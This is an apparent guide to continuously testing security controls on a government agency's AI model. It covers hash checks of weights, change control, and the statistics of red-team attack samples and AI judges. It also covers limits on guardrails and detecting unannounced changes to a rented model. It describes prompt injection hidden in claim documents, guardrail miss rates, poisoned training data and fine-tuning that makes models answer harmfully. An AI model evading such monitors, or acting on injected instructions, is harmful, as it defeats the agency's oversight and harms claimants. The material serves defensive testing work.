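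An organization can also define the desired state by listing what it prohibits, such as software versions with known flaws, or what it expects to find, such as a set of files and the hash of each. It can also describe a person's usual behavior, for example that an employee normally logs in from one region between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. A login at midnight may then be a problem, whereas a wrong setting definitely is one.

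Takamura and Licata write one test for each narrow protective goal, which they call a sub-capability. To find these goals, they list the steps of an attack, such as getting into a network or gaining a foothold there, and ask what would stop each one. They prefer this to testing each control separately because controls can all pass their own tests and still fail to protect the system together.

One goal in the hardware volume of IR 8011 is that only authorized devices are on the network. The test compares the devices that the monitoring tools found with the authorized list, and any device not on that list is a defect. The claims agency could write a similar goal for its model, that only approved weights run on the servers.

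The agency would have to write such tests itself. By December 2023, NIST had released four volumes of IR 8011, covering the method, hardware, software and software vulnerabilities, according to its *Automation Support for Control Assessments* (2023). NIST plans volumes on subjects such as account privileges and configuration settings, but none specifically on AI models. It presents the published tests as samples and encourages organizations to add their own.

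There is little evidence of how well the method works in practice. The examples of complete testing systems in the 2025 draft are conceptual, and NIST is not building such a system. Eight years after the first edition, Takamura and Licata were still asking reviewers whether their organizations had ever used the method. NIST closed the comment period in April 2025 and planned to issue a final version. The basic comparison of desired and actual states is sound even if an organization does not adopt the rest of the method.

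### Splitting a control into testable statements

An organization can base its tests on the statements in SP 800-53A, like the six for SI-7. Part f of CM-3, the control for managing changes, requires an organization to "monitor and review activities associated with configuration-controlled changes to the system". SP 800-53A splits that sentence in two:

- CM-03f.[01]: the organization monitors these activities.
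- CM-03f.[02]: the organization reviews these activities.

A script can test the first statement by making a harmless change and confirming that the monitoring software recorded it. For the second, the script can confirm that a reviewer signed off on the record, but not that the reviewer read it.

Takamura and Licata also add a few words to each statement to limit it to what is being tested. In the hardware volume, "changes to the system" becomes "changes to the devices and device sub-components of the system". The claims agency could similarly write "changes to the weights, training pipeline and standing instructions of the system". If the agency puts that wording in its security plan, an assessor can judge the agency against the narrower statement.

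One test can also depend on many control statements. The test for unauthorized devices depends on at least nine, including parts of AC-19, AC-20, CM-3 and CM-8. If the test fails, a failure in any of them could be the cause.

### The parts of a checking system

A checking system needs an inventory, collectors, a scheduler, test code, a store for the results, and a way to send alerts and repair tickets. The claims agency uses these parts together when it checks its weights.

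The inventory lists the eight servers and the model files that each should have. The scheduler starts the hourly check at 2:00 p.m. It also starts a check whenever the deployment tool reports a new model. A small program on each server, called a collector, computes the hash of each model file and sends it to a central store. The test code reads these hashes and the approved hashes from the store and compares them.

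Seven of the eight servers match, but the fifth does not. The system adds all eight results to the verification log, alerts the security staff on duty and assigns a repair ticket to the person responsible for that server. Somebody has to assign these responsibilities in advance. Takamura and Licata, for example, would make one person responsible for removing an unauthorized device, another for authorizing it if it belongs, and a senior official for deciding whether to accept the risk.

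The approved hashes need as much protection as the weights, because an intruder who can change both will pass every check. Takamura and Licata recommend that the test code be able to read the store but not alter it, and that only authorized people be able to change the desired state. At the claims agency, the account that writes new weights should not be able to approve their hash.

One checking system can serve many AI systems and ordinary ones, which spreads the cost. But it also becomes an attractive target for attackers, because it has access to every server and a list of their weaknesses.

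### Six controls in the claims system

The table gives one possible set of tests for the claims system. The agency chose the intervals, using NIST's suggestion as a guide for RA-5.

| Control | Desired state | Data source | Test | When it runs | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI-7, integrity | Every server has loaded the approved weights | Hashes from the program that loads the model, and from stored files | Compare with the approved hashes | At each load and every hour | Refuse to load the model, take the server out of use and alert security staff |
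| CM-2, baseline configuration | Software, model settings and standing instructions match the approved record | A collector on each server | Compare the two lists | At each deployment and every day | Restore the server or correct the record |
| CM-3, change control | A second person approved each change beforehand | Deployment records and change requests | Match each change to an approval | Before each deployment and every day | Block or reverse the change |
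| AC-6, least privilege | Each account has only the permissions on the approved list | Permissions from the storage and identity systems | Compare the lists, then attempt a forbidden action | At each permission change and every day | Remove the permission and review how anyone used it |
| SC-7(10), exfiltration | Servers can send data only to approved addresses | Firewall rules and the results of test transfers | Try to send a harmless file outside | After each network change and every week | Cut the server's outside connections and examine past transfers |
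| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | No serious known flaws, and a scan of every model version | A vulnerability scanner and model release records | Scan, then compare the scan and release dates | At deployment, after each retraining or library change, and every week | Install a patch or ask the authorizing official to accept the risk |

For SI-7, the timing of the hash check matters. If a script checks the model file at 2:00, an intruder replaces it at 2:05, and the server loads it at 2:10, the script will have verified a file that the server never used. The safest place for the check is in the program that loads the model, which can hash the data as it reads it and exit if the hash is wrong.

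The hourly check of stored files is a useful addition, and it takes little time even for a large model. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. A server that reads and hashes one gigabyte a second would check them in 140 seconds, or about 4% of each hour.

The agency also has to list every file that affects the model's behavior. A small add-on file, or a change to the file that converts text into numbers, can alter that behavior while the main weights stay the same. Even with a complete list, the check proves only that the files are the ones the agency approved. If someone poisoned the training data before the approval, the poisoned model will still match its hash.

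**CM-2.** Because the model is retrained every month, the desired state has to change every month too. If staff approve a new model on Monday but don't update the approved record until Wednesday, the check will raise false alarms for two days, and the people who receive them may learn to ignore them. The agency can avoid this by releasing the model and updating the record in a single approval step.

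This record should include the standing instructions because a one-line edit to them can redirect thousands of claims. A collector can detect such an edit by comparing the text in use with the approved text, but the comparison doesn't show whether the edit was a good one.

The CM-3 check before deployment can stop an unapproved change, and a daily check looks for changes that bypassed the deployment tool. Each day, a script searches for an approved request dated before each difference that the CM-2 collectors found. CM-3 also requires reviewers to consider security and privacy explicitly. The script can confirm that they filled in that part of the form, but not that they reviewed the change carefully.

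For AC-6, a test that compares lists of permissions has to work out each account's combined permissions, including those inherited from groups. The inference service may have no permission of its own to change the weights, but belong to a group that has it. Takamura and Licata note that in some directory services it is hard to see which privileges a user inherits from a group.

Comparing the lists checks whether the control is implemented, but it is also useful to test its effectiveness by trying to break the rule. A script signs in as the inference service and tries to write a harmless file to the folder that holds the weights. If the write succeeds, the permissions are wrong, even if the list looks correct.

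For **SC-7(10)**, the test transfer should use several routes, such as web traffic, email and internet address lookups, because a firewall that blocks one may allow another. The agency should also confirm that each blocked attempt raised an alert. These tests do not cover leaks through the model's ordinary answers, so the agency also needs to run repeated statistical tests on the model's outputs.

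A system can fail the RA-5 vulnerability scan without having changed. If a server passes on Monday and a researcher publishes a flaw in one of its machine-learning libraries on Tuesday, the server now has a known weakness. The agency therefore needs to scan regularly, even in months when it changes nothing. It also scans after significant changes, and it counts every retraining and library update as "significant" so that no one has to judge each case.

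### SI-6 and CM-6(1)

Two parts of SP 800-53 explicitly specify checks of this kind. Neither is in the moderate baseline, so the claims agency would have to add them when it tailors its controls.

CM-6(1) requires an organization to name system components and use automated tools to manage, apply and verify their settings. A typical tool holds the approved settings, compares them with each server's settings every half hour and corrects any differences. The tool should record each difference before correcting it. Otherwise it could undo an intruder's change every half hour without anyone learning of the intruder.

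SI-6 requires an organization to test its security functions and to decide whether the system should shut down, restart, or do something else when a test finds an anomaly.

The claims agency could apply SI-6 to its hash check. Once a day, a script would place a dummy model file with a wrong hash on a test server and confirm that the loading program refuses it and that an alert reaches the security staff. Without this test, a broken checker that always reports "match" would look the same as a working one.

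The agency could let the system remove one or two servers automatically but require a person's approval to remove more. If one of eight servers has the wrong weights, the other seven can take over its work. But if a mistake in the approved record makes all eight appear wrong, an automatic shutdown would stop the sorting of claims altogether.

### Failed tests and missing results

A failed test does not always show what is wrong. Takamura and Licata recommend three levels of investigation, which the agency could apply to the mismatch on its fifth server.

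When the actual state differs from the desired state, the first step is to decide which one is wrong. Someone may have put the wrong weights on the server, or staff may have approved new weights and forgotten to record the new hash. The test code reports the same mismatch in both cases. In the second case, the server is fine and the record needs correcting.

The agency then works out which controls failed. If an administrator installed the weights without approval, change control (CM-3) failed. If the administrator should not have had permission to install them, least privilege (AC-6) failed too. SI-7 worked in both cases, since it detected the problem.

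Finally, the agency looks for a deeper cause, especially if the same defect keeps returning. Administrators may lack training, or have so much work that they skip steps. Takamura and Licata consider findings about causes more valuable than a list of individual defects. Fixing the release process prevents several more defects like the one on the fifth server.

A test that catches every defect will often raise false alarms, and narrowing what it counts as a defect can make it miss real ones. Takamura and Licata suggest using two tests in sequence. The first flags anything suspicious, and the second examines only those cases to remove the false alarms. For the weights, the first test could flag every hash that differs from the currently approved one. The second could check whether the flagged hash matches a previously approved version, which would suggest that someone had restored an older model.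 A restored model still needs a ticket, but it is less alarming than an unknown file.

Missing results need as much attention as failures. If seven servers report a match and the eighth reports nothing, a dashboard that counts only the results it receives will show a 100% pass rate. The eighth server may well be the one with the problem, because an intruder who controls a server can also turn off its collector.

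Takamura and Licata therefore add tests of the data itself. These measure completeness, the share of devices that send full data (87.5% here), and timeliness, the share that send data within the required period. The organization sets a minimum for each and raises an alarm when either falls below its minimum. Takamura and Licata would let an automated test replace a manual one only once it is at least as complete and timely as the manual one.

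A third result, besides pass and fail, helps keep such gaps visible. In *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a system that reports "inconclusive" when required evidence is missing or no longer applies. The organization's policy then determines whether to block the change or allow it as a recorded exception.

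Their system also ties each piece of evidence to the configuration that produced it. They tested it with records from 80 runs of RepoAudit, an AI tool that looks for bugs in code. When they switched from one OpenAI model to another, the system stopped accepting the evidence from the old model. The claims agency could follow the same rule by attaching the hash of the current weights to every result that depends on the model. After each monthly retraining, those results would become inconclusive until the tests ran again.

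This bookkeeping takes little time. Lupo and colleagues' system needed at most 1.1 milliseconds to update one result after a policy change, and 1.62 seconds to update 1,000. These times come from a single computer and exclude running RepoAudit or the model behind it. The tests themselves are likely to take most of the time and money, so an agency gains little by limiting how often it recalculates its status.

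### What a machine can and cannot check

Software can fully check a statement if both the desired and the actual state are available as data. For example, it can check whether hashes match, whether a setting has the approved value, and whether an account has a permission that is not on its list. These checks are deterministic, so the same data always produces the same result.

Many controls are only partly checkable. The table shows some examples:

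| Control | What software can check | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Permissions match the approved list | Whether the list grants more than each account needs |
| CM-3, change control | Each change has an earlier approval | Whether the reviewer considered the risks |
| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Scans ran on time and found no known serious flaws | Whether it is reasonable to leave a flaw unpatched |
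| AT-2, security training | Each employee completed the course this year | Whether employees understood it and act on it |
| PL-1, planning policy | The policy exists and has a recent review date | Whether the policy suits the agency |

Software can check only the least important part of training and policy controls. A script can confirm that every employee completed a course, but not that any of them would recognize an attempt to poison the training data. Software also cannot check whether staff understand their roles during an attack or whether an official was right to accept a risk, so assessors have to interview people and read documents.

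Language models could do some of this reading, for example by comparing a policy with a list of required topics and flagging any that are missing. But the result would be less dependable than a hash comparison. Lupo and colleagues argue that an assessment of a deterministic tool stays valid until the tool's program, rules, scope or environment changes, but that a provider can replace the model behind an AI tool without changing its name. An agency that used a model to read its policies would therefore have to keep testing the model too.

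Automated checks also depend on human decisions. Someone at the claims agency chose which files to hash, wrote the list of permissions and decided that the wrong weights could go undetected for up to an hour. If the permissions list wrongly lets the inference service change the weights, the AC-6 comparison will still pass every day. A person who understands the system has to review these decisions from time to time, especially when the agency changes what the model does.

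## How can controls on a model's inputs and outputs be tested repeatedly?

A filter on free text is less predictable than a hash comparison. Anyone can submit a claim to the agency and could hide an instruction to the model in the supporting documents. A filter for such instructions will catch some wordings and miss others, so the agency has to measure how often it works.

The controls most affected are SI-10, which requires an organization to check the validity of the inputs it lists; SI-15, which requires it to check that a program's output matches the expected content; and SI-4, which covers monitoring, including attack detection. Software can determine some things with certainty, such as whether a claim number has ten digits or whether the model's answer is one of the permitted categories, but not whether a paragraph contains a disguised instruction, whether the model's note reveals another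 claimant's details, or whether a burst of odd claims is an attack. For these, the agency runs a sample of test attacks and estimates the share that its controls catch.

Researchers usually report the reverse figure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) point out in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that this rate describes one session and may not be reproducible, so a tester needs several runs. They also call for attacks that suit the application. The claims agency would learn little from a filter's score against attacks on a banking chatbot.

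The agency also needs to know how many harmless inputs the filter blocks, since a filter that blocked everything would catch every harmful one. Filters that block too little are also common. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, AI models that screen requests for another model. The LlamaGuard models let through 97–99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5–21.8% of harmful ones.

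When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low rate of wrongful blocking can block many more harmless claims than attacks. If 10 of 10,000 monthly claims contain an attack, a filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 2% of other claims will stop nine or ten attacks and about 200 harmless claims.

### How many test attacks are enough?

If a filter fails on a fraction *p* of attacks, the chance that it stops *n* independent attacks in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 attacks, that chance is 4.9%. If the filter stops all 300 attacks, the agency can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure raises that limit to about 1.6%. To show a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, the agency would need about 3,000 attacks and no failures.

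The attacks have to be independent, but in test sets they often aren't. A team can turn 50 attacks into 300 by wording each one six ways. If all six wordings of an attack always succeed or fail together, the agency has run only 50 independent trials, and a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below 5.8%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used an AI model to write six versions of most questions, but counted each question, not each version, as the independent unit.

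Independent trials are even scarcer for the detection part of SI-4. A monitoring tool looks for patterns across many requests, so 300 prompts from one simulated attacker count as only one trial. If the agency stages 20 separate attacks and the tool detects them all, it could still miss up to 14% of such attacks.

The agency also has to decide which attacks its score should represent. In AI 800-3, a statistical guide summarized in NIST's *New Report* in February 2026, NIST distinguishes a system's score on a fixed set of test questions from the score it would get on the wider population of similar questions. The second score is more uncertain because it depends on which questions the testers happened to choose. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. The first score is enough to check whether last night's update weakened the filter, but the agency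 needs the second to state in its security plan that the filter misses fewer than 1% of attacks.

Detecting a change takes more attacks than most people expect. Testers often choose 5% significance, which means that an unchanged filter sets off the alarm in 5% of comparisons, and 80% power, which means that the test detects a real change of the chosen size four times out of five. Under these settings, Kaplan calculates, the smallest detectable change is 2.8 standard errors. For a fall in the catch rate from 95% to 90%, with *n* attacks before and *n* different attacks after, the standard error is the square root of (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10)/*n*. Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to five percentage points gives an *n* of about 430. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

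| Catch rate falls from 95% to | Test attacks needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 94% | about 8,200 |
| 92% | about 1,060 |
| 90% | about 430 |
| 80% | about 70 |
| 70% | about 30 |

A few dozen attacks can show that a filter has broken, but not that it has slightly weakened. Raising the statistical power to 90% would increase the required sample from 430 to about 580. A test using Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points.

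The agency can test with fewer attacks if it runs the same ones on the old and new versions. Suppose the old filter catches 190 of 200 attacks and the new one catches 180. If each filter had faced a different set of attacks, the difference would fall just short of significance at the 5% level. Now suppose both faced the same set, and the new filter missed 12 attacks that the old one caught but caught two that the old one missed. McNemar's test, which Young used to compare guardrail models, uses only those 14 attacks. Its statistic is (12 − 2)²/(12 + 2), or about 7.1, well above the 3.84 needed for significance.

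*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, has a simpler measure, the share of requests for which the type of outcome changed, such as from "answer" to "escalate to a person". In the example it is 14 out of 200, or 7%. Staff can use these changes to decide which requests to inspect, though a change is not necessarily a fault. The measure misses answers that get worse without changing type. It also picks up random variation, since a model can respond differently to the same request. Kaplan cites an earlier study in which versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave conflicting responses to the same request 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, respectively. But random variation should move roughly as many attacks in one direction as in the other, so a split of 12 to 2 would still be suspicious.

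### Scoring the answers

Scoring an input filter is simple because it either blocked the attack or did not. For SI-15, someone has to read the model's answers and decide whether they contain anything they should not. An agency that tests hundreds of answers every few days will probably use another AI model, known as a judge, which itself makes mistakes.

The method in *Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects for these mistakes. People label a small set of answers, and the testers use these labels to estimate how often the judge recognizes a real failure and how often it wrongly reports one. They then adjust the pass threshold for the much larger set that only the judge has scored. For example, if a judge recognizes 90% of real failures and wrongly reports 2% of good answers as failures, it will report a failure rate of about 2.9% for a system whose true rate is 1%. An agency with a 1% limit would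 reject this acceptable system if it did not adjust the threshold.

The judge's errors matter less when the agency compares two versions, because a consistent bias affects both scores. This holds only if the agency uses the same judge both times, so if it replaces the judge, it should score the stored answers again with the new one. Kaplan found that the judge caused only 2–16% of the variability in such comparisons. Most of the rest came from the tested models' own randomness, so adding questions would improve the measurement more than using a better judge would.

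### Choosing a pass threshold

The agency should base the threshold on the harm it can tolerate, and set it before seeing any results. If officials expect 500 attacks a year and can accept 25 getting through, the filter needs to catch 95% of them. But the agency should not require a test score of at least 95%, because a filter that truly catches exactly 95% of attacks would fail about half of its tests.

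A better approach is to set both an acceptable and an unacceptable catch rate and put the threshold between them. With 430 attacks, the agency could treat 95% as acceptable and 90% as unacceptable, and pass any filter that catches at least 400. The test would then fail a 95% filter about 3% of the time and pass a 90% filter about 2% of the time. These error rates are lower than when comparing two samples of 430, because a fixed threshold adds no sampling error.

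A single overall threshold can hide a serious weakness in one area. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear shifts in two kinds of behavior while the average over seven kinds did not change. The agency could set a stricter limit for leaks of personal data than for wrongly sorted claims, and score each type of attack separately. But each extra score needs its own sample and can add false alarms.

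### False alarms

An organization that runs statistical tests on 100 controls every three days completes about 122 rounds a year. A 1% false-alarm rate per test would produce about 120 false alarms a year, with at least one in 63% of rounds. If five controls fail that year, only about 4% of the alarms would be genuine.

Kaplan found such chance results when comparing two samples from each of 40 unchanged model configurations to measure the noise. Two of the 40 comparisons appeared to show a significant change in one kind of behavior, which is the number expected at a 5% significance level.

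A stricter test would produce fewer false alarms. Young, who made 45 comparisons, divided the 5% significance level by 45 and required each result to be significant at about 0.1%. If the organization with 100 controls lowered its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%, it would expect about one false alarm a year. But detecting the fall from 95% to 90% would then take about 1,230 attacks in each sample, compared with about 640 at the 1% level.

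The organization can do less testing by repeating the test only after an alarm. If it acts only when the second test, using new attacks, also raises an alarm, it again expects about one false alarm a year. However, it will miss more real faults in any one round. A test that detects 80% of real faults will detect and confirm only 64%, though later rounds give it further chances.

### NIST's proof about fixed guardrails

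Statistics describe how a filter performs against the attacks in the sample, but attackers keep looking for new ones. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, senior NIST scientist Vassilev (2026) concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST announced the mathematical proof behind this conclusion in June 2026.

The proof assumes a policy divides all possible prompts into acceptable and forbidden ones. It treats all the guardrails together as a "checker", a program that confirms a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the program can verify. In the first version of the theorem, prompts can have any length and computing power is unlimited. There are then infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt makes a longer prompt that is also forbidden.

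Vassilev then adapts an argument that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

1. Pick a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n*". There are only finitely many programs of length *n* or less, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Imagine a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until the checker confirms the statement for some prompt, and then outputs that prompt.
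3. This program can be much shorter than *n*, because the only part of it that grows with *n* is the number *n* itself.
4. If the search ever succeeded, a short program would have output a prompt that no short program can output. The checker can therefore never confirm the statement, even where it is true.

A second theorem extends the result to real systems, which limit the length of a prompt.

The formal result is narrower than NIST's description of it and does not by itself prove that every useful filter can be beaten. It shows that the checker cannot confirm a truth about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt. A filter has to determine whether the prompt breaks the policy, and it can block a prompt without any information about such programs. For example, a rule that refuses every prompt is finite and lets no attack through, although it makes the system useless.

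The practical conclusion has better support from experience. Vassilev describes many ways to hide harmful intent in ambiguous language and cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. Testing every prompt is also impossible, because even with a length limit, a prompt can be as long as a shelf of books.

NIST reports three recommendations from Vassilev. Organizations should have red teams that constantly try to find new attacks before real attackers do. Organizations should also keep updating their guardrails against the attacks they discover, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

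This advice makes sense even if you doubt the theorem. An attacker can keep trying, so a high catch rate gives less protection than it seems. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. The agency therefore needs monitoring under SI-4 that detects repeated attempts, as well as a good filter under SI-10.

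### Keeping the test set useful

A test set loses its value once developers have seen it. They fix the failures it reveals, and the score rises even if the filter is no better against other attacks. Young's results suggest how large this effect could be. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate of the ten guardrail models overall, was right on 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of the 145 new prompts. For Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the gap was only 6.5 points. Qwen3Guard's gap may be partly due to harder prompts, since many of the new ones disguised harmful requests as research or business tasks. The small sample also gave a margin of error of about eight points. Neither difficulty nor sampling error is likely to account for a gap of 57 points, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of familiarity and difficulty.

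The claims agency could divide 1,000 test attacks into 570 that developers may study and 430 that a separate team keeps sealed. Developers would learn only their overall score on the sealed set. Repeated use would still make that score less reliable, because if developers try 50 versions of a filter and keep the one with the best sealed score, that score will partly reflect luck. The agency should therefore limit how often developers can request a sealed score and retire any sealed attack whose details they have seen. NIST has begun to offer sealed testing through its AI Technology Evaluation program, which NIST (2026) described in July. Volunteers submit models for testing on data they have not seen. NIST also drafted voluntary practices for automated tests of language models, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments on them until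 March 31, 2026.

Attacks also go out of date. *RADE* recommends testing each update on two sets: a permanent one, which shows whether old weaknesses have returned, and a fresh one, which represents new conditions. The agency can take fresh attacks from its red team, published research and real attempts that its monitoring tools recorded. The draft taxonomy from Hamin and colleagues classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge and by the stage of the system's life cycle, so staff can use it to look for combinations that no test covers.

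New attacks make scores harder to compare over time. If the catch rate falls from 95% to 91% in the month the agency replaces a quarter of its attacks, the new attacks may be harder to catch or the filter may be weaker. The agency can find out by also running the new attacks on last month's version, so it should keep the old model, filter and settings until it has finished the comparison.

### Testing again after a change

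The agency already treats results that depend on the model as inconclusive once the weights change. It should apply the same rule when the standing instructions, the filter or the retrieval data (the documents that the software looks up and attaches to a request) change. If the agency adds a document of benefit rules every day, running all 430 attacks each time may cost too much. It could run about 30 after each new document, which is enough to detect a sharp drop in performance, and run the full set every week and after each retraining.

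Two studies have measured how much a change of model can matter. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 attack prompts to four models and later to their successors. Half of the prompts were text only and half included an image. People who did not know which model had written an answer rated how harmful it was, and gave 82,256 ratings in all. The table shows the attack success rates from the study's appendix:

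| Models | All prompts | Text only | With an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19% to 27% | 30% to 26% | 9% to 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 9% to 19% | 12% to 20% | 5% to 19% |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 62% to 55% | 63% to 60% | 61% to 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 39% to 34% | 31% to 33% | 47% to 35% |

The newer GPT and Claude models were easier to attack overall. Based on these figures, a tester who used only text would have concluded that GPT had improved. However, the study's main text gives much lower rates for the two older models, under 7% for GPT-4o and under 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. With those rates, the overall increases would be larger, and GPT's text-only rate would also have risen. The size of the changes is also uncertain because different groups of people rated the two generations. All eight models are now old, but an agency could use the same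 design to test any replacement.

Kaplan studied a change more like the claims agency's monthly retraining, fine-tuning two small open-weight models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, it seemed unaffected with reasoning on. It gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions, compared with none for a version trained only on correct answers. With reasoning off, the same fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 42%.

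The claims agency should therefore test with the same reasoning setting it uses for real claims, and retest if someone shortens or disables the reasoning to save money. Kaplan caused the change deliberately and studied only two models, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary retraining has this effect.

A model that passes a test before an update can still behave unsafely after it, even if the new training data is harmless. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) includes experiments on a small Llama model with a hidden fragility. The model's safety scores fell sharply after further training on ordinary data and stayed low after hundreds of training steps.

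An agency that rents its model may not know when to test again. Six of the nine AI providers reviewed in *Silent Updates* (2026) publish safety comparisons between versions, but a model name can refer to whichever version is newest, so the model may change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025, run under the same model name. In August, harmful behavior was about ten times as common as helpful behavior, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. The comparison used only 14 prompts and an AI judge, and another team had run the August test, but even a small scheduled test would probably detect a reversal that large.

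## What can be verified when another company runs the model?

Suppose the claims agency gives up its eight servers and rents a model from a supplier. Its software sends each claim to the supplier's servers through an application programming interface (API), and the servers return an answer. The agency still has to meet its controls, but many of the parts those controls protect now belong to the supplier.

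### Shared controls and SA-9

The agency could already inherit a whole control, such as the guards at a data center. NIST also allows hybrid controls, in which a supplier implements, assesses and monitors one part and the system owner does the same for the rest. NIST warns that this adds risk if it is unclear who is responsible for what.

Most of the agency's technical controls become hybrid when it rents a model. The table shows one way to divide the checks.

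| Control | What the agency can check | What only the supplier can check | What falls between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-7, integrity | Hashes of its standing instructions and its own software | Hashes of the weights at each load | Whether the model's answers still resemble an earlier sample |
| CM-3, change control | Approvals for its own instructions, filters and choice of model | Approvals for new weights and server software | Whether the supplier gave notice of each change that the agency detects |
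| AC-6, least privilege | Who holds the keys to its API account | Which employees can alter the weights or read stored claims | Whether the supplier rejects a key that the agency has canceled |
| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Scans of its own software | Scans of the supplier's servers | Whether the supplier's scan reports arrive on time and cover the right service |
| SI-10 and SI-15, input and output checks | Its own filters, and test attacks on the whole system | The supplier's built-in filters on their own | Which filter missed a successful attack |

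SA-9, the control for external system services, applies when another company runs the model. According to CSF Tools' *SA-9*, a reprint of the control, an organization must specify the controls its providers are required to use, document who oversees what, and monitor the providers' compliance on an ongoing basis. The organization chooses the monitoring methods, so one agency could decide to read the supplier's annual report, while another could decide to compare 250 of the model's answers with a stored sample every day.

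FedRAMP's version of SA-9, reprinted in Cloudaware's *SA-9 External System Services (L)(M)(H)*, leaves less choice. It requires external systems that handle federal information to meet a FedRAMP baseline and the federal continuous monitoring requirements.

According to NIST's discussion of SA-9, the organization has no direct control over how a provider implements or assesses its controls. The organization's own authorizing official is still responsible for the risk.

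### Why the agency cannot hash the weights

SA-9(7), an enhancement that is not in any baseline, calls for the ability to check the integrity of information while it is in an external system. An agency could check its own documents this way by downloading them from the supplier and hashing them, but it cannot do this with the supplier's model weights.

Computing a hash requires every byte of the file. The supplier of a closed model keeps the weights secret and its API returns only the model's answers, so the agency cannot compute the hash itself. The supplier could send a hash, but this would not prove that the hashed file produced the answers. An open-weight model run by a supplier has the same problem, because the agency can hash its own copy but not the one in the supplier's memory.

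In principle, a supplier could attach to each answer a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists newer ways to verify a model's answers, but these also need the supplier's cooperation.

### Pinned versions and change notices

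The simplest substitute for a hash is pinning, which means requesting a fixed version of the model by name. For example, the name "claude-opus-4-5-20251101" includes the date of one version of Anthropic's Claude. Newer names, such as "claude-fable-5-2", have no date, so the agency should ask for written confirmation that the name will always refer to the same weights.

Suppliers handle withdrawn versions differently. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail. The agency would notice immediately, but it would have to stop sorting claims if it had no tested replacement. Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, has sometimes redirected requests to another model instead. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that on January 29 it began answering requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model with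 a different, 14-billion-weight model. Together AI announced the change in its public changelog, but software that still used the old name would have kept running without an error.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On November 23, 2026, for example, it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. OpenAI notifies affected customers by email and in its documentation. It gave six months' notice before shutting down one image model on December 1. The agency needs notices from the company it buys from, because that company may set its own retirement dates, as Amazon Bedrock does for Claude models.

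Retirement notices do not cover everything that can change under the same name, such as the server software or the supplier's hidden instructions. Suppliers can also change a service by accident, and they cannot give notice of a change they have not detected. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

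### Comparing answers with a reference sample

The agency can check for unannounced changes by comparing the model's current answers with a reference sample. Gao and colleagues developed a test of this kind using open-weight models, which they could run themselves to produce the reference. They gave the same 25 prompts to the reference model and the model under test, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each. Most models generate text partly at random, so a single answer per prompt would reveal little.

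The test takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). It then computes:

*difference* = *average matches within the reference sample* + *average matches within the API sample* − 2 × *average matches between the samples*

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average, but two answers from different sources match at only nine. Adding the two same-source averages and subtracting twice the cross-source average gives a difference of 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sources ran the same model, the difference should be close to zero. To see whether six could be due to chance, the testers repeatedly draw two samples from the reference model and count how often the difference is at least six.

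With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across changes that included quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, a milder form of quantization.

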